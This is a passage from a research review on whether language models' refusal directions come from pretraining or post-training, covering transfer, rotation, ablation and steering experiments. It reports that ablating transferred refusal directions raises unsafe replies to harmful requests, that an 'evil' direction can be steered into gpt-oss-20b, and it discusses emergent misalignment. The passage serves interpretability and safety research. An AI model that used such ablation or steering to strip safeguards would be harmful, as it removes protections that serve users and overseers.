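McCann experimented on nine runs of Pythia 70M, a base model, and fitted the rotations to ordinary text from the Pile, a large public training corpus, so refusal had no special part in the fit. But the directions McCann tested concern sentiment, names and the size of numbers, not refusal. Without rotation, adding one of these directions to a model from another run changed the predicted words 1.8 to 10 times as much as adding it to the model it came from.

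McCann's measure counts any change in the predictions, including disruption, so that larger change does not mean that the vector worked better. The change also need not conflict with the near-zero effect that Chang and colleagues found, because they ablated the unrotated direction instead of adding it. Adding a vector from another model can produce activations that the target's layers rarely receive, whereas ablating one usually removes very little.

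McCann predicts that steering vectors will transfer once rotated, and treats the failure of the unrotated vectors as qualitative confirmation. That failure is only half of the prediction, since the rotated vectors might fail too. After rotation, a dictionary of features from one run reconstructed another run's activations well, but the token-to-token strengths of individual features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between the runs, up from almost zero. A rotation can evidently match most of the variation and still misplace particular features, possibly including refusal.

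Models of different sizes also come from separate runs, and their activations may not have the same number of coordinates. Chang and colleagues credit Oozeer and colleagues (2025) with using a fitted map to transfer refusal between two model sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred probes and steering vectors between sizes using affine maps, which can stretch and shift activations as well as rotate them. They concluded that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces. Separate pretraining runs therefore seem to produce many of the same features in different coordinates, but this does not show that refusal is one of them.

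Bosco and Srinivasan moved refusal directions even between architectures. Their main target, Falcon-Mamba 7B, is a state-space model, which passes information along the text through a running state instead of attention. They took directions from the transformers Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, rotated them, and ablated the results in the target. They also tested RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply.

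| Target | Source | No ablation | Rotated direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Ablating Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, so the borrowed directions worked about as well. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where a random direction already had a large effect, and for Zamba2's attention output. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the rotation. When they used raw activations, the coordinates with the most variation dominated the fit, and the rotated directions barely affected Falcon-Mamba. Putting every coordinate on the same scale first raised the rotated directions'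 cosines with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction from 0.68 for Llama and 0.35 for Mistral to 0.998.

As further evidence of a shared representation, Bosco and Srinivasan rotated a classifier for harmful requests from each transformer into Falcon-Mamba and tested it on categories of request that were used neither to train the classifier nor to fit the rotation. Each rotated classifier did well on the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's own classifier and worse on the same hardest category. They argue that a rotation that had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own axis would not show this pattern. But if the rotation had lined up the two classifiers' axes, their scores would rise and fall together on any category. The result shows that the alignment generalises to new kinds of harmful request, but it doesn't separate refusal from harmful content.

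Two of their other results suggest that the distinction matters. In five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, a classifier detected harmful content from internal activations with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99. Activations also separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in Codestral-Mamba, a code model with little safety training that rarely refuses. But adding the model's own "refusal direction" never made it refuse at any strength that left its text coherent. A direction computed in the usual way can therefore represent harmful content even in a model with little refusal behavior for it to control.

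### What failure between unrelated models can show

Each pretraining run has its own coordinates, so the descendants of the three base models would have different refusal directions even if all three base models had learned to refuse in exactly the same way. The same should hold for almost any other concept, including ones that pretraining certainly teaches. The relative rise of 0.003 is therefore not evidence against the pretrained-refusal reading.

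Both readings therefore predict that an unrotated direction will fail to transfer between runs and that siblings' directions will be interchangeable. Their directions could be interchangeable because post-training strengthened a refusal direction already in their base model, or because the same examples taught refusal to two copies with the same coordinates. The success of rotated directions also fits both readings, since the two fine-tuned models could have learned to refuse in pretraining or in their identical safety training.

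The control rules out the idea that refusal directions work in any model of the same architecture, and it shows that a failed transfer is weak evidence about whether the target can refuse. All twelve of Chang and colleagues' models had learned to refuse, yet unrotated directions from other runs had almost no effect on any of them. The control cannot show whether shared coordinates are enough for transfer when the target has not learned the behaviour. To test this, researchers need a target without refusal training, or a behaviour that the target cannot have learned.

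### A sharper test with neutral text

One way to make the control more informative is to supply the shared coordinates through a rotation and then test a base model. Call two separately pretrained base models A and B, and their fine-tuned versions A′ and B′. The test would have four steps:

1. Fit a rotation from A to B on neutral text, with no harmful requests, refusals or chat templates. Using the two base models keeps post-training out of the fit.
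2. Compute the refusal direction in A′ and rotate it.
3. Ablate the rotated direction in B and in B′, and measure refusal of harmful requests.
4. Repeat the procedure with a direction for something that both base models clearly represent, such as sentiment, to check that the rotation works.

Model B inherited nothing from A and had no refusal training. If the rotated direction controls B's refusals, shared ancestry cannot explain the effect. Interpreting a failure to control them requires the comparison with B′.

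| Effect of the rotated direction in B | Effect in B′ | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers refusal | Lowers refusal | Pretraining gave B refusals that depend on a similar direction |
| No effect, although B refuses some requests | Lowers refusal | B's own refusals work differently, and post-training added the mechanism that the direction controls |
| No effect | No effect | The rotation missed refusal, or A′ and B′ refuse in different ways |

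The test uses ablation because it is more informative than addition about B's own refusals, as it is within a family. If B refuses too rarely for a drop to be measurable, that alone is evidence against the pretrained-refusal reading for B. Even if ablation reduces B's refusals, the direction may represent either refusal or the harmful content that triggers it.

The main technical risk is in the first step, where neutral text may vary too little along the refusal direction for the fit to place it accurately. The low alignment Chang and colleagues found without template tokens and the weak results Bosco and Srinivasan got with raw activations both suggest that this could happen. Success with sentiment would not rule out this problem, because ordinary text varies a lot in sentiment. Success in B′ would be better evidence that the rotation had placed the refusal direction correctly.

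Some existing work already fits maps between models without using refusal data. *PRISM* (2026), which studies models that call software tools, fits a linear map on benign inputs alone to transfer intervention directions from a smaller model to a larger one in the same series. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* fits maps between Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models on 10,000 prompts from the Pile and uses them to transfer classifiers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) comes closest to the sharper control, because it transfers interventions that suppress refusal through maps trained without refusal data. To serve as that control, these designs would need to test refusal in a receiving model that has had no post-training.

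The models for such a test already exist. DataDecide has released its base models, and Chang and colleagues have released the versions they fine-tuned. Researchers could use the fine-tuned model from one run as A′ and the base and fine-tuned models from another run as B and B′. They would first need to check how often these small base models refuse.

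## Controls with directions for other concepts

The early transfer studies left open whether refusal directions transfer any better than other directions. Researchers can check this by testing directions for other concepts in the same pair of models. They need to compare refusal with both a concept that the base model certainly learned in pretraining and a behaviour that it cannot have learned then.

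Truth is a good example of a concept from pretraining, since a model trained on a large part of the web can distinguish some true statements from false ones. A truthfulness direction shows how well transfer works when both models have the concept. The opposite case is a planted behaviour that only fine-tuning could have taught, such as treating an invented codename as the name of a real city. If directions for planted behaviours don't work in the base model but refusal directions do, it becomes more plausible that refusal comes from pretraining.

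The base model has no planted behaviour to measure, so a direction for a planted behaviour can normally test only backward transfer. A fair comparison would also test backward transfer for the truthfulness and refusal directions, but the best data on truthfulness are for forward transfer.

### Truthfulness and refusal in the same models

Du and colleagues compared the two concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a truthfulness direction by difference-in-means, using six sets of simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They tested each set with a direction computed from the other five. Each prompt contained four labelled examples so that the model would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE".

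They measured steering by the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, *D* = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the intervention effect is the share of the possible increase in *D* that steering achieves:

effect = (*D* after − *D* before) / (1 − *D* before)

For example, if steering moves *D* from −0.80 to 0.82, the effect is 1.62/1.80 = 0.90. For true statements, the researchers steered in the opposite direction and used the matching formula.

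The base model's truthfulness direction remained usable in two fine-tuned models, the official Instruct model and a model with only SFT. Its effect ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 and differed from that of the fine-tuned model's own direction by between −0.03 and +0.04. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the base model's direction did slightly better. The results for Mistral 7B were similar, with differences of at most 0.02.

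The base model's refusal direction gave much more mixed results. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model refused harmful requests in the ablation tests and harmless requests in the addition tests. The last column is the change produced by the base model's direction divided by the change produced by the fine-tuned model's own direction.

| Fine-tuned model | Intervention | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction | Relative effect |
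|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | ablation | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | addition | 0% | 100% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | ablation | 99% | 79% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | addition | 1% | 100% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | ablation | 85% | 4% | 13% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | addition | 3% | 68% | 27% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | ablation | 98% | 0% | 87% | 0.11 |
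| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | addition | 2% | 75% | 9% | 0.10 |

On the same scale, the truthfulness direction scores between 0.96 and 1.06 in the two Llama models. So directions within a family do not all transfer equally well, and in Llama Instruct the refusal direction fails to transfer.

For refusal, Du and colleagues report results only on forward transfer and cite Kissane and colleagues for backward transfer. They did not test the truthfulness direction backward either, and another of their experiments suggests that such a test might fail. They copied activations between models at the points where a model seems to retrieve a fact. Copying from the base model to the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but copying from the fine-tuned model to the base model often failed, even though the facts came from pretraining.

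### Token positions in the Llama comparison

The truthfulness directions all came from the same layer and token position, but the refusal directions did not, because Du and colleagues picked the most effective candidate for each model. The three Llama refusal directions all came from layer 11, but the token was fourth from the end in the base model, second from the end in the SFT model and last in the Instruct model.

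This difference may matter a lot. The base model's prompt ended with a line break, the label "Assistant" and a colon. If each of these is one token, the fourth token from the end is the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal more of harmfulness than of refusal. The base and Instruct directions could therefore differ even if post-training had changed nothing.

The Llama ablations are also weak evidence about transfer, since ablating the base model's direction barely lowered refusal even in the base model. Adding the direction is more informative because it worked in the base model, but its effect differed greatly between the SFT and Instruct models.

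Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refusing in general, and that preference optimisation later reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But the SFT model is a separate fine-tune of the same base model on the public Tulu 3 dataset, not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, so any difference between the two training procedures could explain the gap.

The SFT and Instruct models were trained separately, but adding the SFT model's refusal direction to the Instruct model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests. Ablating that direction cut the Instruct model's refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. The two models' refusal directions could partly replace each other, while the base model's direction could not reliably replace either. The inherited-coordinates reading explains this easily, since similar training on two copies of a network should add similar components.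 It is also possible that both rounds of post-training attached refusal to the same pretrained signal, and that the base model's contrast between harmful and harmless requests missed it.

Qwen and Gemma are a cleaner test because both directions in each pair came from the same layer and the last token. Gemma's result agrees with Llama's, as the base direction has about a tenth of the effect of the fine-tuned model's own direction. A mismatch in position therefore cannot fully explain the weaker effect, although Gemma's base model received a slightly altered template.

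In Qwen, by contrast, ablating the base direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, which is 89% of the effect of ablating the chat model's own direction. Even so, Du and colleagues count this as another failure of transfer. Adding the base direction worked less well. Vector length affects addition but not ablation, and the researchers did not rescale the vectors, so a shorter base vector could explain some of the difference.

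Together with Kissane and colleagues' ablations in the base models, these results show different patterns in Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen, ablating either model's direction nearly stops refusal in both the base and chat models. This is what we would expect if refusal came from pretraining, although Qwen's pretraining text probably included instruction data. In Gemma, ablating the chat model's direction stops the base model's refusals, but ablating the base model's direction hardly affects the chat model's. That would happen if the chat direction contained the base model's signal plus a new component, and the chat model could refuse using the new component alone.

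### Planted behaviours that transfer backward

Most studies of planted behaviours fine-tune a released chat model instead of a base model. The chat model has had other post-training, but it lacks the planted behaviour, so it can serve as the base model in a test of backward transfer.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give the clearest examples of planted behaviours in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of a numerical function identified only by a random six-letter name, whose meaning the model could not have learned in pretraining. After training, the model could often describe the function in words, although no training example did so. In a similar task, the model learned distances to a real city identified only by a label such as "City 12345".

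The researchers trained small add-on matrices in a single layer and left the other weights unchanged. On both related and unrelated text, the add-on produced nearly the same vector, apart from its sign and size, at every token they examined. They averaged these outputs into one vector and added it to the original model. For the function 3*x* + 2, the original model could then answer questions about the codename, though less reliably than the fine-tuned one. A direction from a fine-tuned model can therefore work in the original model even when pretraining did not teach the behaviour.

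Two features of this experiment make success easier than it would be for refusal. First, every layer after the add-on is identical in the two models, so adding its average output to the original model comes close to rebuilding the fine-tuned one. Ordinary post-training changes all the layers. Second, the vector didn't need to contain a new concept. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the function or city, and that fine-tuning links the codename to it by finding a vector that points to that representation.

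*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) gives a similar result for a preference. It studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, and follows a preference for owls through successive generations of students. Each student's direction is the average shift in its activations from the untreated model's. Adding directions from students that carried the trait made the untreated model name the owl in 21% of completions with one kind of prompt and 19% with another. It never named the owl with directions from students of a neutral parent or from tenth-generation students in which the trait had disappeared.

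Because those last two controls also come from fine-tuned models, they show that the effect depends on the trait and not just on some displacement caused by training. However, the steering took place at layer 26 of a 28-layer model, so the vector may have raised the score of the word "owl" almost directly.

A case from safety research shows how hard it is to tell what fine-tuning added to a model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not compute an "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. They instead computed one in a variant that other developers had fine-tuned to be less restrained, and added it to the original model. The original model's responses then reached an average evil score of 62 out of 100, though with a very large spread. But the original model had surely already learned what evil behaviour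 looks like, and the variant's fine-tuning may only have removed the tendency to refuse. Zeng and colleagues also did not test random vectors of the same length.

### Emergent misalignment and sibling models

Emergent misalignment might look like a better planted behaviour. It occurs when narrow training on bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracts a direction for it by running the fine-tuned model and its starting model on the same inputs and averaging the difference:

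*v* = mean[*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(starting)]

When injecting a vector of this kind produces misalignment in a target model, the target may already have had the necessary representation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found this in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. Before any training on bad advice, Nadaf gave the model identical responses after two prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one, and used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, whereas a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

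Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning also reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to none. But it eliminated the narrow trained behaviour too, so the removal was not very selective. Even so, it would be unsurprising for a misalignment direction to transfer backward if the starting model already represented reckless speakers. That model had been post-trained, so Nadaf leaves open whether the representation came from pretraining.

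Emergent misalignment is more useful for studying siblings. Three models fine-tuned separately on medical, financial and sports advice shifted their activations in much the same direction. Their similarity on Nadaf's measure was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomised adapters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for shared components in three such siblings made from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The same three attention heads ranked among the top five in every sibling.

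They replaced those heads' outputs in one sibling with the outputs from another, then measured how strongly the altered sibling preferred misaligned answers. On their scale, 0 means no more effect than the starting model's outputs, and 1 means the same effect as the sibling's own. Average scores for the six swaps ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, although the test used only nine prompts. Models that share starting weights can therefore develop partly interchangeable components even when trained on different data. The interchangeable refusal directions in Chang and colleagues' siblings may have developed in the same way.

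### Directions that do not work in the earlier model

Steering does not always reproduce a fine-tuned behaviour in a model that lacks the fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B to link two behaviours. Steering the fine-tuned model towards one of them then also produced the other, but the same kind of steering did not do so in the model without this training. The vector could activate the first behaviour, but the link to the second depended on weights that only the fine-tuned model had.

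Reasoning models provide a more realistic example. They often backtrack, abandoning one line of reasoning for another, typically after writing "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in 300 of the reasoning model's traces. The researchers ran the base and reasoning models on those traces and recorded the activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking point. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average at these positions to get a direction.

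The base model's direction and the reasoning model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model increased words such as "wait" and "hmm" by about the same amount, but adding either to the base model did not. The base model's direction also had a larger effect than several controls, including the average activation and directions for other steps of reasoning, although random noise had some effect too. The base model's direction did not point noticeably towards "wait" or "but" in the output matrix, so a direct push towards those words does not explain the result.

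This is forward transfer without backward transfer, and it resembles what happened with the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation, which they suspect encodes something more abstract than backtracking.

The result counts against the strongest form of the inherited-coordinates reading, in which every direction from a fine-tuned model also works in its base model. The base direction worked in the reasoning model, so the two models' coordinates were similar enough for that transfer, but the reasoning model's direction had no comparable effect in the base model. Shared coordinates alone therefore do not explain why adding a chat model's refusal direction makes a base model refuse. The base model's later layers must also be able to use the direction, even if the model seldom refuses without it.

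The comparison is limited because Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model, which wrote all the traces. The base direction therefore reflects how the base model processes such text, not what it would write. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed. Counting "wait" and "hmm" could miss changes of approach that the base model expressed with different words.

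These cases suggest that a planted behaviour transfers backward when it uses something the earlier model could already express, so the vector only has to activate it. The owl preference and the codenamed function both meet this condition. Coupled behaviours and backtracking seem to need new processing in later layers, which the vector doesn't supply. Refusal could be of either type, depending on how well the base model can already write refusals.

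### Features that appear only in the chat model

Researchers can also search for behaviours from post-training without choosing a concept in advance. A crosscoder is a joint dictionary in which each feature has one direction for the base model and one for the chat model. If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature appears to be unique to the chat model.

Many features that appear to be specific to the chat model are also present in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* checks for this by finding the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations, then dividing the base model's multiple by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In Gemma 2 2B, the usual training method produced 3,176 apparently chat-only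 features, and most of them failed versions of this check. When a different method was used to keep features sparse, most of the apparently chat-only features passed.

Several of the features that passed relate to refusal, including one for requests for harmful instructions and one for stereotypes. Others respond to questions about the model's own feelings or to false statements by the user. About 40% are active mainly on chat template tokens. To test their importance, the researchers added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a reply, where refusals usually become apparent, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%.

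This is evidence that the base model does not represent harmful requests in all the ways the chat model does. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from a crosscoder whether a feature is new or whether an old one has become active in new situations. Galichin and colleagues favour the second explanation because they built a working refusal direction for the same chat model from features learned on its base model.

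Chat-only features could also provide a better comparison for backward transfer. The experiment above used the chat model's later layers, so it doesn't show how the base model would respond. Adding the same features to the base model and running its own remaining layers would show how well features learned in ordinary chat training transfer backward. Features for questions about the model's feelings would be a good choice because they have little to do with harm.

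### A scale for refusal transfer

With both reference points in hand, researchers could place refusal on a scale between them:

score = (refusal transfer − planted transfer) / (pretrained-concept transfer − planted transfer)

A score of 0 means the refusal direction transfers no better than a direction for something the base model never learned. A score of 1 means it transfers as well as a direction for something the base model certainly learned.

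Each of the three transfer values needs the same definition. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swaps vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between related Qwen and Llama models, and divides each gain by the gain from the recipient's own vectors. That works for mathematics, but a base model has no vector of its own for a planted behaviour. For backward transfer, the effect in the fine-tuned model is a better yardstick:

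transfer = (rise in the behaviour in the base model) / (rise in the behaviour in the fine-tuned model)

Both rises should come from adding the same vector to prompts on which neither model normally shows the behaviour. For refusal, these are harmless requests. A planted behaviour needs a trigger so that it is absent from most of the fine-tuned model's replies and adding the vector can make it more frequent.

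The numbers in this example are invented. The pretrained concept is writing in French, and the planted behaviour is signing replies with a made-up name.

| Direction | Base model, before and after | Fine-tuned model, before and after | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in French | 1%, 82% | 0%, 90% | 81/90 = 0.90 |
| Signing with a made-up name | 0%, 18% | 0%, 90% | 18/90 = 0.20 |
| Refusing | 3%, 66% | 2%, 92% | 63/90 = 0.70 |

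The score is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.71, so refusal behaves more like the pretrained concept. If the made-up signature had transferred at 0.65 instead, the score would be 0.05/0.25 = 0.20, even though refusal still transferred at 0.70. Without the planted behaviour as a control, a researcher would report a transfer of 0.70 in both cases and might draw the same conclusion.

A score of 0.71 only locates refusal between two example concepts, so it does not mean that pretraining supplied 71% of refusal. Different examples could change the score, and testing several concepts of each kind would show by how much. None of the studies described here measured all three values in one pair of models, so nobody can calculate a real score from their results.

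### When the scale fails

The score is undefined if the two reference points transfer equally well, because the denominator is then zero. If both transfer well, shared coordinates are enough for all three directions to transfer, so the success of refusal is uninformative about its origin. If both transfer badly, the method may not work in that pair of models. The score is also unreliable when the two reference points are nearly equal. Suppose the planted behaviour transfers at 0.80, the pretrained concept at 0.90 and refusal at 0.85, which gives a score of 0.5. With 100 prompts per test, each value has a standard error of about 0.05, and an error of that size in the refusal value alone would move the score to 0 or 1.

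Differences in vector length or layer can also make concepts appear to differ for reasons unrelated to training. A longer vector changes the model's activations more, and a vector added near the output can make particular words more likely without much further processing by later layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales its comparison directions to match the length of the original vector. Vectors of equal length may still have unequal effects, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. A researcher could instead use one layer for all three concepts and adjust each vector until it has the same effect in the fine-tuned model, as in the invented example, then apply it unchanged to the base model.

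The planted behaviour should also be similar in kind to refusal. A refusal that is counted as soon as the model writes "I'm sorry" is easier to trigger than a change that runs through a whole reply. If the planted behaviour also began with its own short phrase, a direction's direct effect on the output would have an equal chance of triggering either behaviour.

The planted reference point may also be unreliable if it comes from narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts, preferences or other behaviours. Their activations differed from those of the models they were trained from, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and steering the fine-tuned models with those differences produced text resembling the training data. The paper attributes this constant bias to overfitting and warns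 that such models may be poor stand-ins for chat models. A planted direction that comes mostly from this bias might transfer better or worse than one from ordinary post-training, so the zero point of the scale could be wrong.

The same study found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the bias. This suggests that a practical design would be to add a modest number of examples of the planted behaviour to a normal post-training dataset and train a base model once on the combined data. The refusal direction and the planted direction would then come from the same fine-tuned model, after the same amount of change to the weights.

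Even this design would test only the effect of adding a direction. A base model doesn't show the planted behaviour, so ablating the planted direction would remove no behaviour, and the scale has no zero point for ablation. A score near 1 would therefore leave open whether the base model relies on the refusal direction when it refuses by itself.

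## Evidence from training checkpoints and altered pretraining

Transfer experiments compare finished models, so they give only indirect evidence about when refusal developed. Researchers can look for the refusal direction at each stage of training by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They can also test whether pretraining affects refusal by changing the pretraining data and keeping post-training the same.

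### The refusal direction during the training of OLMo 3

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo 3 7B, whose pretraining and post-training checkpoints have been released by the research institute Ai2. The author computed a refusal direction in the final Instruct model and the matching difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model, called the proto-refusal direction. Both were taken at layer 16, from a template token just before the reply. Their cosine similarity was 0.155 (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.162).

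At that cosine the directions are 81 degrees apart, and the base model's direction accounts for only 2.4% of the squared length of the final one. Random directions in a space of this size have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a quarter of the variation lay along one axis, random vectors with the same pattern of variation would tend to lie closer to that axis, and their absolute cosines would typically be about 0.2.

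Reblitz-Richardson therefore also used a matched null of random directions with the same covariance as the residual stream. The 95th percentile of the null cosines was 0.070. The measured cosine is about twice that, so the base model seems to contain a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

Even the precursor is uncertain, because the null depends on how it is constructed. At the same token in the Instruct model, most of the variation lies in about 15 dimensions. A cosine of 0.155 would be well below the paper's null of 0.41 for comparing the refusal direction with a moral judgement direction there. The null of 0.070 may be lower because the refusal direction lies where activations vary little, so matched random vectors rarely align with it.

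Noise could also make the cosine too low, since random errors in the two directions pull it towards zero. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by splitting the 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in half 200 times and comparing the directions from the two halves. The reliability, corrected for the smaller samples, was 0.99 in both models. Dividing the measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities leaves it at about 0.16. With reliabilities of 0.5, the same measurement would have implied a true cosine of 0.31. A split-half check detects only random noise, so it would miss a systematic cue such as how the prompts end.

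The proto-refusal direction did not move closer to the Instruct model's refusal direction during the last stage of pretraining. Across 13 checkpoints from that stage, its cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, but its cosine with the Instruct model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

### The comparison with moral content

A low cosine would mean little if post-training had changed every direction this much. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson tracked a moral subspace, the space spanned by three directions that each separate morally loaded text from neutral text in a different dataset. The cosine between this subspace in the base model and in the post-trained one was 0.757. SFT caused the whole drop, and preference optimisation and reinforcement learning barely changed the cosine. The paper emphasises that the subspace reached a cosine of 0.999 with its final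 form during pretraining, but that figure compares base checkpoints with each other, so it doesn't measure the effect of post-training. The proto-refusal direction also reached 1.0 on the same measure.

Post-training therefore rotated the moral subspace by about 40 degrees, while the direction separating harmful from harmless requests became almost perpendicular to its original direction. A general scrambling of the coordinates is thus unlikely to explain the value of 0.155. The two measurements are not fully comparable, however, because the moral directions are averages over the words of a text and the refusal directions come from a single template token. The prompt format could therefore account for part of the gap.

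Activations in the Instruct model also vary less along its refusal direction than along at least 90% of matched random directions, whereas the base model's proto-refusal direction is near the 37th percentile for variance. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built most of the refusal direction from scratch, in a part of the activation space that the model otherwise uses little.

A refusal direction that first appears during fine-tuning could still respond to representations learned in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal in OLMo 3 depends on, using 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The test replaced part of the information reaching the reply position for one request with the corresponding part from the other. Replacing only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 24% of the full effect on the refusal signal, compared with 66% of the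 effect on moral judgement in a parallel test. Replacing only the part along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that refusal responds to harm rather than to moral content in general. The figures support a weaker claim, because about two thirds of the effect on refusal also lies outside the harm direction. In a related comparison, the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and moral judgement included zero. The pattern also differs in Llama 3.1 8B, where moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. In that model at least, refusal depends heavily on the kind of content that OLMo 3 had learned to represent before post-training.

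OLMo 3 is not ideal for these measurements because it refuses fairly few harmful requests. It declined 62% in one test and only about 17% of the most severe ones in another. Ablating the refusal direction at layer 16 alone raised refusal from 62% to 78%, while a different form of ablation, built into the weights at layer 19, lowered it from 57.5% to zero on a similar test. It is therefore unclear whether the direction compared with the base model's is the one that controls refusal. The cosine also comes from a single model and does not measure backward transfer, because adding the Instruct model's direction might make the base model refuse even if the base model's own contrast points elsewhere.

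### When ablation starts to work

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) measured both the refusal direction's angle and its effect on refusals in a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B. Ai2 has released the base version of this model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. At each stage, Labunets computed a new refusal direction from 60 harmful requests and a harmless set, ablated it, and used a classifier to count refusals.

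The base model rarely refused, and ablation made almost no difference. From SFT onwards, the model refused nearly every request, and ablation lowered refusal. The effect was considerably larger after DPO than after SFT, even though the directions from all the post-trained checkpoints, unlike the base model's, were closely aligned with the final one.

A direction that controls refusal is clearly present in this model by the end of SFT. The evidence that it was absent earlier is much weaker, because the base model had little refusal for ablation to remove. Adding the base model's direction would have been more informative. Labunets acknowledges that the base model may have refusal mechanisms that this method misses.

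Labunets also proposes a way for SFT to create the direction. Suppose that a training reply begins with the word *w*. Write *v*(*w*) for that word's vector in the output matrix and *p*(*k*) for the probability that the model gives to each possible word *k*. The gradient of the loss on this first word, with respect to the final activation *h*, is:

gradient = −*v*(*w*) + Σ *p*(*k*) *v*(*k*)

A training step applied directly to *h* would move it against this gradient, towards the vector for *w* and away from the average vector of the words the model predicted. If most refusals in the training data begin with "I", training on most harmful requests pushes the activations in nearly the same direction. The mean activation for harmful requests then moves in that direction, which shifts the difference in means too.

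Real training changes activations only by changing the weights, so Labunets took one very small training step on each example and measured how the activations moved. At layer 7, the main axis of these movements had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Steps towards refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards compliance moved them the opposite way.

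These measurements used the finished Instruct model, which limits what they can show about the refusal direction's origin. Once a direction controls refusal, any training step that makes refusal more likely will tend to move activations along it, whether the direction came from pretraining or SFT. Repeating the measurement in the base model would be a better test, because it would show whether the first steps of refusal training already move activations towards the later refusal direction.

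Another Labunets experiment gives clearer evidence that post-training data shapes refusal directions. Labunets fine-tuned the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words in the refusals from 1 to 16, and compared the models once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations behind refusal spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. The starting model and questions were the same each time, so the wording of the refusals probably caused the difference.

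### Different training methods from the same base model

Nguyen and colleagues taught each of three base models to refuse using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on replies that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. In each model, the resulting refusal directions differed from one another and from the base model's. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning method's. If fine-tuning only strengthened a refusal direction that the base model already had, all three methods should have produced nearly that direction.

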